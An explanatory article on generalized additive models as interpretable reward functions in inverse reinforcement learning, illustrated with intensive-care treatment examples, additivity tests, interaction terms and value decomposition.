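# Generalized additive models as interpretable reward functions in sequential decision making

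## Rewards, learning them from behaviour, and additive models

A reward function assigns a number to each situation that a decision maker can be in, high for good situations and low for bad ones. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions in sequence, assumes that a decision maker wants the largest possible total of these numbers over time. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that adds up separate curves, one for each input. A reward function that is a GAM could, for example, have one curve for heart rate and another for blood pressure. Someone who knows the task can look at each curve and object if it is wrong.

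Statisticians have used GAMs since the 1980s, and computer scientists have inferred rewards from behaviour since about 2000, but the combination is recent. Most of the direct evidence on it comes from *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), in which Chang, Adam and colleagues tried to recover the goals of intensive-care doctors from hospital records.

### Decisions in sequence

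An intensive-care doctor treats acute hypotension, a dangerous drop in blood pressure, mainly with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Every hour she looks at the patient's measurements and chooses a dose of each, often none. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) sets this task up as a mathematical problem, using 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. It sorts fluid doses into four levels and vasopressor doses into five, giving 20 possible choices an hour, and follows each patient for up to 72 hours. In roughly 85% of those hours, the doctors gave neither treatment.

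The usual form for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- The state s is what describes the patient now: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and so on.
- The action a is the pair of doses.
- The transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) give the chance that a patient in state s who receives a will be in state s′ an hour later.
- The reward r(s, a) is the number for that hour.
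- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

The doctor's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that she picks action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three hours from now counts as 0.9³, or 0.729. With γ = 0.5, it counts as only 0.125, so the doctor has little reason to look past the next hour or two.

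"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the patient got there. Futoma and colleagues thought this too strong for real patients and treated the measurements as noisy signs of a hidden state. The hourly grid is also a simplification. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, object that clinicians measure and treat at irregular times, and that a model with fixed steps cannot distinguish an hour on a drug from four hours on it. A model with both simplifications is still enough to explain what a reward is.

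### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

A researcher can estimate transitions from the states and actions in hospital records. The records don't contain rewards, so someone has to invent them.

Futoma and colleagues designed their reward with a critical care physician. Mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, has a common target of 65 mmHg. If the next MAP was 65 or higher, the reward was 1. Below that, it fell in straight segments, with bends at 60 and 55, and reached 0 under 30. Patients with adequate urine output got a more lenient threshold, because a doctor worries less about the exact pressure while the kidneys are working. Specifying the reward for this one vital sign took a lot of judgement. The team designed a second reward that penalized high lactate (a sign of possible organ damage), but used it as a separate task, so they never had to decide how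 to weight lactate against MAP.

That last question is the difficult one. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, but too high a dose can itself cause shock, so the reward has to specify how much weight the benefit gets relative to the harm. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes the same point with self-driving cars, where the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and specify exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

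Different designers choose different rewards. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) tried three on the same patients: one built from MAP and urine volume, one from the estimated probability of death, and one that gave 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 for dying. The three resulting policies earned similar rewards, all higher than those of the doctors' recorded behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, though the problem had just four actions (nothing, fluids, vasopressors, both), and policies with similar scores can still treat a given patient differently.

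Wang and colleagues wrote a reward for treating sepsis, organ failure brought on by infection. The reward is the negative of SOFA, a standard organ-failure score, minus a constant times the vasopressor dose. SOFA gives points for each threshold a patient crosses; for bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble, the thresholds are 1.2, 2.0, 6.0 and 12.0 mg/dL. Their version leaves out blood clotting because too many measurements were missing. SOFA already scores the circulation by vasopressor dose, so the reward penalises the policy twice for using the drug. Blood pressure itself does not appear in the reward. These choices are not unreasonable, but a doctor might disagree with them.

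### Inferring the reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an expert's observed behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*).

Copying the expert is simpler than learning a reward. A program can learn from records that doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, and do the same. But Chang and colleagues argue that this yields the rule without the goal behind it, which is to keep the pressure above 65. In a hospital with different drugs or protocols, the rule may be useless while the goal still applies. Doctors can also inspect a goal and compare it with what they meant to do.

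Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy when the number of states is finite. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is a₁. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a, each entry of

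(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

is zero or more. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the discounted total that the expert can expect from each state. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads. So the condition holds when no alternative leads, on average, to a better place.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, since every policy is then optimal, and so do many less trivial rewards. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that clearly separate the expert's action from the next best and have small values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) still starts from the observation that behaviour typically identifies a reward only in part. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), maximum causal entropy had become the most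 popular formulation. It assumes, roughly, that the expert chooses better actions more often, rather than always choosing the best.

### Linear rewards and the temperature problem

A list with one reward per state is hopeless for patients, who have too many possible states. Ng and Russell therefore also considered a linear reward,

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …,

where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w a list of weights. Pieter Abbeel and Ng kept this form in their influential 2004 work on learning from a teacher. It is easy to read: a positive weight on a feature means the expert wants more of it, a negative weight less.

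Doctors mostly want a measurement to stay within a range, not to be as high or as low as possible. Chang and colleagues give the example of body temperature, which should stay between 36 and 38 degrees. A sensible reward is higher at 37 than at either 35 or 39. But if the feature is temperature itself, a linear reward's value at 37 is exactly halfway between its values at 35 and 39, so it cannot be above both. Whatever the weight, the reward always rises with temperature, always falls, or stays constant.

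A linear reward can handle this with a different feature, one that equals 1 if the temperature is between 36 and 38 and 0 otherwise. However, the researcher then has to know the range beforehand, when the aim was to learn it.

Others had already looked for nonlinear rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) describes an extension by Choi and Kim in which the algorithm builds its own yes-or-no features, so that the reward is piecewise constant. It also describes rewards based on Gaussian processes, which estimate the reward at a new state from its similarity to stored states. The paper itself proposes a deep neural network, which can represent the temperature range without hand-designed features. But the network can also combine its inputs in any way, so nobody can plot the reward once there are more than two or three inputs.

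### The additive model

A GAM lies between the two. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced it for ordinary prediction, where the aim is to predict an outcome y from features x₁, …, x_D:

g(E[y]) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and f₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a shape function, a flexible curve that depends on only one feature. If every f_j is a straight line, the GAM is a linear model. The link function g maps the expected outcome, which may be bounded, to the sum, which can be any number. For example, when y is death or survival, E[y] is a probability p and the usual link is log(p/(1 − p)), so a sum of 0 corresponds to p = 0.5 and a sum of 2 to about 0.88.

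A reward can be any number, so it needs no link:

r(s) = f₀ + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f_D(s_D).

Chang and colleagues used a reward of this kind in a sepsis simulator with coarse measurements. They chose the values to compare methods and warn that the numbers may not be clinically meaningful, but they serve well for arithmetic. Three of the four curves are:

| Feature | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
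|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −0.8 | 0 | −1.0 | | |
| Systolic blood pressure | −1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | | |
| Glucose | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

For heart rate and blood pressure, levels 0, 1 and 2 are low, normal and high. Glucose has five levels, and the middle one is best. We assume normal oxygen here, so the fourth curve, for oxygen, adds 0.

A patient with a high heart rate, low blood pressure and glucose one level above the middle has a reward of −1.0 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −2.6. The doctor gives a vasopressor, and at the next step her blood pressure is normal and nothing else has changed, so the reward is −1.0 + 0 − 0.4 = −1.4. A reader can see that the gain of 1.2 comes entirely from the blood pressure curve. If the drug had raised her blood pressure too high, that curve would have added −0.6 and the gain would have been 0.6. A straight line cannot make normal blood pressure better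 than high and high better than low.

The gain would also have been 1.2 if her heart rate had been low instead of high. An additive reward cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Some hand-written rewards are already additive. The one by Wang and colleagues is, though not called that, because it adds up scores that each depend on a single quantity. The blood pressure reward by Futoma and colleagues is not additive, because its threshold depends on urine output.

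Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every total the same, so the height of a single curve has no meaning until a convention fixes it. The usual convention is to centre each curve by subtracting its average over the data and adding that average to f₀. If we assume for simplicity that patients are spread evenly over the levels in the table, the blood pressure curve averages −0.6, and its centred values are −0.6, 0.6 and 0. The heart rate curve becomes −0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, glucose level 3 becomes 0.08, and the constant becomes −1.68. The first patient's reward is still −1.68 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.08 = −2.6.

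But high blood pressure now lies exactly on the zero line of the centred plot, so a hasty reader could think it harmless, even though it is still 0.6 worse than normal. Zero on a centred plot means the average for these patients, so the useful information is in the differences between points on a curve.

### Inductive bias

Data never fully determine a curve. Suppose the records include patients at 37 and 39 degrees but none in between. A steady slope, a sudden drop at 38 and a gentle bend all fit equally well, and the learning method determines which one appears on the plot. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to select some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

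Hastie and Tibshirani's method is a simple example of this. They estimated each point on a curve by fitting a straight line to the observations near it. A setting called the span determines how many observations count as near. The smallest span makes the curve run through every observation, noise included, and the largest makes the whole curve one straight line. They chose the span by checking how well the curve predicted observations left out of the fit. They also warned against the cruder method of averaging nearby observations, because it makes large errors at the two ends of the data, where all the neighbours are on one side. In intensive care, many of the sickest patients are at these ends, so this bias could distort a reward where a doctor would most want to check it.

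Leaving out interactions is an inductive bias, as Zhang and colleagues note, and so is assuming smoothness. Both make the model easier to read, but either can make it wrong if the true function has sharp jumps or joint effects.

### Where additive rewards came from

Hastie and Tibshirani created the generalized additive model by replacing the weighted sum in a generalized linear model with a sum of smooth curves. They recommended it as a fully automatic way to find non-linear effects, with no "detective work" for the statistician. For decades most such curves were smooth. In 2012 Lou and colleagues instead built them from boosted trees, which are many small decision trees added one after another to reduce the remaining error. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues published neural additive models, in which each curve is a small neural network.

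By then GAMs were common in medicine, business and science, but Chang and colleagues wrote that nobody had used one in IRL to extract an expert's goals. Of the five earlier methods in their comparison, three use a linear reward, one uses a deep network, and one uses a decision tree that handled only five features because its size grows exponentially with their number. For their own reward they chose NODE-GAM, a GAM made of soft decision trees. It can learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, as their version of IRL required.

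## What an additive reward can and cannot express

Trees, neural networks and splines produce different curves, but every GAM adds its curves together. A GAM therefore cannot express some rewards, however flexible its curves are.

### A test with four numbers

Take a reward r(a, b) that depends on two features. Pick two values of the first feature, a and a′, and two values of the second, b and b′. The reward is additive exactly when

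r(a, b) − r(a, b′) − r(a′, b) + r(a′, b′) = 0

for every such choice. The left side is a mixed difference. It compares the gain from moving a′ to a at one level of the second feature with the gain from the same move at another level.

If r(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b), each of the four curve values appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels. For the other direction, fix a reference pair (a₀, b₀) and use it as a′ and b′. Rearranging the equation gives

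r(a, b) = r(a, b₀) + r(a₀, b) − r(a₀, b₀).

The first term depends only on a, the second only on b, and the third is a constant, so the reward is a GAM.

The blood pressure reward by Futoma and colleagues fails this test. At a pressure of 65, the reward is at its maximum of 1 whether or not urine output is adequate. Just below 65, it is still 1 if urine output is adequate, but lower if it is not. The mixed difference is therefore not zero, so no sum of a pressure curve and a urine output curve can reproduce the reward.

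Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, extends the test to any number of features. The extended test swaps the value of one feature between two states, then computes the same combination of the function's values at the two original and two swapped states. The function is additive if and only if the result is zero for every pair of states and every feature. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible. Real features are often correlated, so some combinations rarely occur, and the records are then not enough to determine whether the result is zero there.

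### Independence in utility theory

Long before anyone applied GAMs to rewards, decision analysts studied when a person's preference for a car or a house can be written as a sum of scores for its attributes. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, gives the example of a car that scores 1 for being red, 1 for having two doors and 0.7 for its 280 horsepower. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the car's total score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

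An additive score requires preferential independence, which means that how a person ranks the values of some attributes does not depend on the fixed values of the others. For example, someone who prefers a red two-door car to a grey one would also prefer a red hatchback to a grey one. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three attributes matter, preferential independence holds for every group of them, and a continuity condition is met, then some additive score reproduces the person's ranking. With two attributes, a further condition is necessary.

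That theorem concerns only the ranking of rewards, but maximizing an expected total also depends on their sizes. Suppose a reward is the product of two features, each of which can be 1 or 2. The four possible rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4. This reward is not additive, because its mixed difference is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1 rather than 0. Its logarithm is additive and gives the same ranking, with values 0, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39. However, replacing the reward with its logarithm can change preferences between gambles. An even chance of 1 or 4 is worth 2.5 on average, so it beats a sure 2, but the two options are equal on the logarithmic scale.

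An additive reward requires additive independence, a condition that Peter Fishburn and later Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed for choices under risk. As Boutilier states it, an additive utility exists if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal distribution for each attribute.

The mixed difference is the simplest case of this. A fair coin toss between (a, b) and (a′, b′) gives each value of each feature half the time, and so does one between (a, b′) and (a′, b). The two tosses have equal expected rewards exactly when the mixed difference is zero.

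One could test a doctor's goals by asking her to choose between two hypothetical coin tosses. In the first, the patient ends up either with good blood pressure and good urine output, or with slightly low blood pressure and poor urine output. In the second, the patient ends up with either slightly low blood pressure or poor urine output, but not both. A doctor whose goals match the reward function of Futoma and colleagues would prefer the second toss, because both of its outcomes earn a reward of 1. An additive reward could not represent this preference.

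Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, applied additive independence to sequential decisions. They wanted to obtain rewards by questioning people, and additivity reduces the number of judgements needed. Heart rate, blood pressure and glucose in the sepsis simulator have 3, 3 and 5 levels, so an unstructured reward needs 45 numbers. An additive one needs only 9: a constant, and one number for each non-reference level of each feature. Regan and Boutilier also noted that a good policy often doesn't require the complete reward, and they developed algorithms that look for policies robust to what remains unknown about it. They tried their methods on autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves) and assistive technology.

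Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, make a weaker assumption than additive independence. The utility is a sum of terms that may each depend on several attributes, and the groups of attributes may overlap. Their method uses minimax regret, which favours the option whose worst possible shortfall, given the person's answers so far, is smallest. The pair terms of a GA2M are a special case of this kind of utility.

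### Two treatments that clash

Suppose a patient can receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Each treatment helps alone, but they interfere when combined. The true reward is 0 for neither, 2 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 1 for both. The mixed difference is 0 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −3. It would be 0 for an additive reward, so no additive reward matches all four values.

We can still fit the additive reward with the smallest average squared error. If the four cases are equally common, the average reward is 1.25. The average is 1.5 for patients on A and 1 for the others, so the fit adds 0.5 for A, and likewise for B. The fitted rewards are 0.75 for neither treatment, 1.25 for each alone and 1.75 for both. The fit therefore ranks giving both treatments first, though for this patient both together are worse than either alone.

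More flexible curves would not help, because each feature has only two values, so its curve is two numbers, and the fit already uses the best ones. No other additive reward could rank both single treatments highest either. In an additive reward, adding A has the same effect whether or not the patient already has B, so if A alone is better than nothing, A and B together are better than B alone.

The fit also depends on how often each case occurs. In a least-squares fit, the errors, weighted by frequency, must sum to zero among patients on A, among those not on A, among those on B, and among those not on B. With four cases, this means that frequency times the size of the error is the same in each, so rarer cases have larger errors. The sizes of the four errors always sum to 3, the size of the mixed difference.

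| Frequency of cases | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True reward) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All equally common | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Both in 1% of cases | 0.08 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Neither in 1% of cases | 2.75 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| A alone in 1% of cases | 0.08 | −0.75 | 1.92 | 1.08 |

In the last three rows, the remaining cases are equally common. The row where doctors seldom give both treatments is the most worrying, because doctors who know the treatments clash would avoid combining them. The fit looks excellent on 99% of the records but assigns a reward of 3.75 to the combination the doctors were avoiding. A program that maximized this reward would give both treatments to everyone. In the next row, the fitted reward is highest for treating nobody. In the last row, the fit correctly ranks B alone highest, but only because it makes A look harmful.

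These are fits to known rewards, whereas IRL must infer the reward from the doctor's choices. Suppose she picks each option with probability proportional to e^r, as the maximum entropy approach assumes for a single decision. She gives A alone 40% of the time, B alone 40%, both 15% and neither 5%. If the reward is additive, e^r is a factor for A times a factor for B, so the choices of A and B are independent under the model. The best-fitting additive model matches the overall rate of 55% for each treatment, and therefore predicts both treatments in about 30% of cases, more than any other option. The combination therefore again has the highest reward.

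Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, produced a similar failure with a trained model. They generated 10,000 data points in which the outcome followed a slope plus a wave along one feature, and a second feature, equal to 1 or −1, determined whether the wave was upright or upside down. The two versions were equally common, so the waves cancelled on average and a neural additive model learned something close to a straight line. This is the right answer for an additive model, but it describes neither group.

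They also varied the share of upright waves from 50% down to 1%, and one can calculate the best additive curve for each share. At 25%, the curve contains an upside-down wave of half the true height. At 1%, it contains almost the full upside-down wave, so it is accurate for nearly everybody but wrong by about twice the wave's height for the 1% whose waves are upright.

### Adding pairs of features

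The most direct remedy is to add terms for pairs of features. A GA2M reward has the form

r(s) = f₀ + Σ f_j(s_j) + Σ f_jk(s_j, s_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs. Each pair term is a surface, which one can plot as a heat map. For the two treatments, let A and B equal 1 if the patient receives them and 0 otherwise. Then r = 2A + 2B − 3AB is exactly right.

With D features there are D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 features have 45 pairs and 57 features have 1,596. Tree-based GA2Ms need a separate algorithm to choose which pairs to include, while the pairwise version of NODE-GAM (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) selects them during training by gradient descent. Neither model can represent interactions among three or more features.

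Pairs also make the model harder to read. Xiong and colleagues point out that understanding one feature may require looking at several heat maps in addition to its curve. If a reward with 10 features includes every pair, a doctor who wants to know how the reward depends on blood pressure has to combine one curve with nine heat maps.

The same reward can also be split between the curves and the heat map in different ways. In the formula 2A + 2B − 3AB, each treatment adds 2 and the combination subtracts 3. But the heat map could equally contain all four rewards, with both curves flat at zero. Chang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with purification, a procedure from Lengerich and colleagues (2020) that moves whatever the one-feature curves can represent out of the heat map and into those curves. If the four cases are equally common, the purified version of the example has a constant of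 1.25, curves that rise from −0.25 to 0.25, and a heat map with −0.75 for neither and both and 0.75 for each treatment alone. The heat map now averages zero along every row and column.

Purification makes the plots unique, which they must be for two people to compare them sensibly. But the purified curves are the best additive fit described earlier, so they have the same faults. A reader who skips the heat map will think that A is worth 0.5, but that is the average of its value without B, which is 2, and its value with B, which is −1.

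This average depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital that gives both treatments in 1% of cases, each purified curve would rise by 1.83 instead of 0.5, even if the doctors had the same goals. Someone comparing two hospitals' curves could easily mistake a difference in patient mix for a difference in goals.

How much pairs of features matter varies widely between datasets. In 2021, Chang and colleagues compared an additive model, an additive model with pairs, and an unrestricted model, all from the same family. For bike rentals, the score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better. For the three hospital datasets, it is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so higher is better.

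| Data | Additive | With pairs | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 100.7 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| SUPPORT2 (AUC, %) | 81.5 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| MIMIC-II (AUC, %) | 83.2 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| MIMIC-III (AUC, %) | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

Adding pairwise terms halved the error on bike rentals, probably because working days and weekends have different busy hours, which a sum of an hour curve and a weekday curve cannot represent. Without pairwise terms, the kind of additive model made hardly any difference, with an error of 100.0 for boosted trees and 99.8 for splines. The purified curves of the pairwise model, used without its heat maps, had a similar error of 100.7.

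On the hospital data, the gaps are about one percentage point, roughly the size of the variation between repeated runs. This is encouraging for additive models in medicine, but it is weak evidence about doctors' goals, because the outcome in these datasets is something that happens to the patient. Risks may add up across measurements even if a doctor's priorities do not, and Futoma and colleagues included an interaction in their reward because a physician thought it belonged there.

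### Features that already contain the interaction

A designer can also keep the reward additive and choose better features. Following Ng and Russell, Shi and Knox (2026) argue in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even linear rewards are generally sufficient if the features capture the nonlinear parts.

The method starts from what the designer fundamentally cares about, an idea from Keeney. A person who lists "avoid traffic" as a goal for a self-driving car should ask why, arrive at "minimize time", and then use trip length as a feature. A causal diagram then helps remove redundant features, and comparisons between imaginary trips determine the weights.

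Defining the reward on outcomes instead of treatments can remove the need for an interaction. Suppose treatments A and B are drugs that each raise blood pressure by one level, and the patient's pressure is low. It stays low with neither drug, becomes normal with either one alone, and becomes too high with both. The blood pressure curve that Chang, Adam and colleagues used in the sepsis simulator gives these outcomes −1.2, 0, 0 and −0.6. Adding 1.2 to each number and dividing by 0.6 gives 0, 2, 2 and 1, the same values as in the example of the clashing treatments. This reward needs an interaction if it is written as a function of the drugs, but only one curve if it is written as a function of the resulting blood pressure.

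That works only if the drugs' harmful interaction affects something the hospital measures. If the two drugs together damage an organ nobody monitors, the reward still needs a term for the combination.

Alternatively, a designer could make the reward of Futoma and colleagues additive by hand-making a feature that measures how far a patient's pressure falls below the threshold for her urine output. The reward would then be a single curve, but the role of urine output would be hidden in the feature's definition, so a doctor could not check it from the plot. The designer would also have to know about the interaction beforehand, which is the same difficulty that linear rewards had with the temperature range. And if pressure and urine output stayed in the model as separate features, nobody could interpret the curves one at a time, because a change in pressure would also change the shortfall.

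### Curves that depend on context

The neural additive experts of Xiong and colleagues keep one contribution per feature but let it vary with the rest of the state. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, that each compute a possible contribution from that feature's value alone. A gate uses all the features to give each expert a positive weight, and the weights for each feature's experts sum to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs. The model adds these contributions to a constant, as a GAM does.

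Given enough experts, such a model can provably approximate any GA2M as closely as one likes. The plot for each feature shows a band between its lowest and highest expert, with the actual contributions as dots inside it. Contributions stay within the band in every context, including contexts that never occurred in training. On California house prices, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119, with most houses near the bottom. A second plot, of longitude with latitude, indicates that houses are more expensive in the coastal areas.

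A penalty on disagreement between a feature's experts controls how additive the model is. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of variation in each feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features, so a GAM scores 1. Without the penalty, the housing model had an additivity of 0.522 and a prediction error of 0.451. A penalty of 1 raised additivity to 0.639 and the error only to 0.458. A penalty of 100 made the model fully additive and raised its error to 0.582, slightly worse than the 0.558 to 0.572 of the nonlinear GAMs in the same comparison. GA2Ms had errors between 0.476 and 0.492.

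Xiong and colleagues count it as an advantage that a reader needs only one plot per feature, while a GA2M also needs one for every pair, so a reward with 10 features takes 10 plots instead of 55. This comparison seems too generous. A reader can calculate the reward of any state from a GAM's curves, but only a range from these bands, because the gate determines where in the band each contribution lies.

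The clashing treatments also show that different models can produce the same totals. In one model, B always contributes 2, while A contributes 2 when B is absent and −1 when B is present. The totals are correct, but they are also correct in the mirror-image model, where A always contributes 2 and B varies. A would look like the unreliable treatment in the first model's plots, and B would in the second's. The totals give no reason to prefer either interpretation, so this is the same ambiguity that GA2Ms have, but without a purification step to remove it.

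### Measuring additivity in an ordinary network

All of these models restrict interactions at least partly through their structure. Di Cecco instead starts from an ordinary neural network and uses the swap test described above to measure how far it is from additive. He takes two data points, swaps one feature, evaluates the network at the four resulting points and squares the mixed difference. He averages the result over many pairs to get a score for each feature.

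The four-point comparison can detect interactions that the second derivative with respect to two features misses. This derivative is zero for an additive function, but many networks are piecewise linear, and within each linear piece it is zero even if the features interact strongly. The interactions appear where the pieces meet, and the four-point comparison can use points on both sides.

The same score can serve as a penalty during training. On California house prices, a small penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the rest raised it to 0.470. So a small part of the interaction in this network accounted for most of the accuracy that interactions added.

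The interactions that remained under the penalty were hard to predict. Di Cecco expected those of latitude and longitude to persist the longest, since location is the main interaction in house prices. Their scores fell by a factor of more than 1,300, while the score for average occupancy, which started smallest, fell by a factor of only 6. Across 20 training runs on four datasets, the correlation between a feature's initial interaction and its remaining interaction at the end averaged 0.25. This counts against choosing the pairs for a GA2M by ranking the interactions in an unrestricted model.

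Additivity did not always reduce accuracy. On three of six datasets, the best additive model beat the ordinary network, and for the strength of concrete it halved the error. Di Cecco also tried three small medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients. On these, the additive models were more accurate than the ordinary network, except for boosted trees on diabetes progression. With so few patients, the network probably learned interactions that were noise. Datasets of expert decisions can also be small, so an additive reward may sometimes be the better estimate even if the expert's true reward has some interactions.

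Di Cecco warns against choosing the penalty by accuracy alone. When he did so on the house-price data, the selected penalty was so small that it barely enforced additivity. He recommends first deciding how much interaction is tolerable.

Di Cecco's experiments concern predictions, but the test only requires evaluating a function at four points, so one could also apply it to a reward network. It would be a useful check on the common plot that varies one feature of a deep network and holds the others at their averages. If features interact, the curve's shape depends on the values at which the others are held. In Di Cecco's network, the latitude and longitude curves kept changing shape as the penalty grew, until little interaction was left. The curves for income and the age of houses barely changed.

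The test draws its points from the data, so a network with a low score can still contain interactions in regions that the data do not cover. This matters more for a reward than for a prediction, because maximizing the reward may lead a program into those regions.

### Additive rewards and the decisions they produce

The value of a state is the expected discounted total of future rewards. If the reward is additive and the policy is fixed, the value also splits into parts:

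V(s) = f₀/(1 − γ) + V₁(s) + V₂(s) + … + V_D(s).

Here V_j(s) is the expected discounted total of f_j alone over an unlimited future. The value function splits into these terms because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which requires no assumption about how the patient's condition develops.

Each part of the value depends on the whole state s, whereas the curve f_j depends on only one feature. For example, future blood pressure depends on current fluid balance, kidney function and heart function, so the blood pressure part of the value depends on all of them. The value is therefore generally not a GAM, and neither is the rule for choosing actions.

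Finding the best policy is harder still, because one cannot optimize the parts separately and add up the results. Suppose that two curves matter, one for blood pressure and one for heart rate, and that a doctor has three options with these (invented) rewards:

| Option | Blood pressure | Heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No drug | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Low dose | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

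The low dose gives the best achievable total, 1.2. The best value for blood pressure alone is 1, as is the best value for heart rate alone. These sum to 2, but no option achieves both.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based a learning method on this split. Each part of the reward has its own learner, which estimates the long-run value of every action for that part. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. They argue that this is better than having each learner recommend an action. In the example, one learner would recommend the high dose and the other no drug, so neither would suggest the low dose.

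The arbitrator's choice depends on what each learner assumes about later actions. Suppose there is no discounting, and that an hour earlier the doctor could have chosen a different treatment, worth 0.75 on each curve and so 1.5 in total, that would leave nothing more to decide. In Q-learning, each learner assumes that the action best for its own curve will follow, so each values waiting at 1. The sum is 2, so the arbitrator waits and ends up with 1.2. In Sarsa, each learner updates its estimates from the action the arbitrator actually takes. Each then values waiting at 0.6, for a total of 1.2, and the arbitrator correctly chooses the treatment worth 1.5. Russell and Zimdars found more generally that local Sarsa leads to the globally optimal policy and local Q-learning does not.

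In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues used the same split to explain a program's choices, by subtracting each part of one action's value from the matching part of another's. Compared with the low dose, the high dose gains 0.4 on blood pressure and loses 0.6 on heart rate. A doctor who disagrees with the choice can see which trade-off she disagrees with. This comparison adds information to an additive reward's curves, which don't show what each drug does.

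An additive reward can thus produce behaviour in which the features interact. A doctor with the two curves above might give a high dose when pressure is low and the heart rate can safely rise, but give less at the same pressure when the heart rate is already high. Although her reward has no interaction between the two features, her treatment of low pressure depends on the heart rate because the drug affects both.

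## How far behaviour determines the shape functions

A plotted curve does not describe the expert's goal if a very different curve would explain her behaviour equally well, which is often the case. Some of the alternatives differ only in their units, which is harmless once the reader knows, but others fall where the plotted curve rises.

### The zero reward, units and constants

The all-zero reward passes Ng and Russell's test. Chang and colleagues note that it is also a solution in max-margin methods, an early family of IRL algorithms with linear rewards.

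The maximum entropy model excludes a reward of zero everywhere. In that model, the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward she can expect from taking a in s, including a bonus for varied choices, and the temperature τ sets how random her choices are. If every reward were zero, she would pick all actions equally often, but the doctors in the data of Futoma and colleagues usually gave neither treatment.

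The model allows another empty explanation, the reward log π(a|s), which is the logarithm of the expert's own choice probabilities and so only restates what she does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from the fact that this reward always fits perfectly. Any policy that gives every action some probability in every state is therefore optimal for some reward, even the policy of a doctor who acts from habit. A sum of curves of the patient's measurements is usually too restricted to reproduce such a policy. An additive reward can therefore fit badly, and a bad fit is evidence that the doctor's goals are not additive or that she is not maximizing anything.

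If the process never ends, adding a constant c to the reward for every hour changes every policy's discounted total by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If treatment affects how long a patient stays, the constant matters, because a bonus for every hour favours policies that lead to longer stays.

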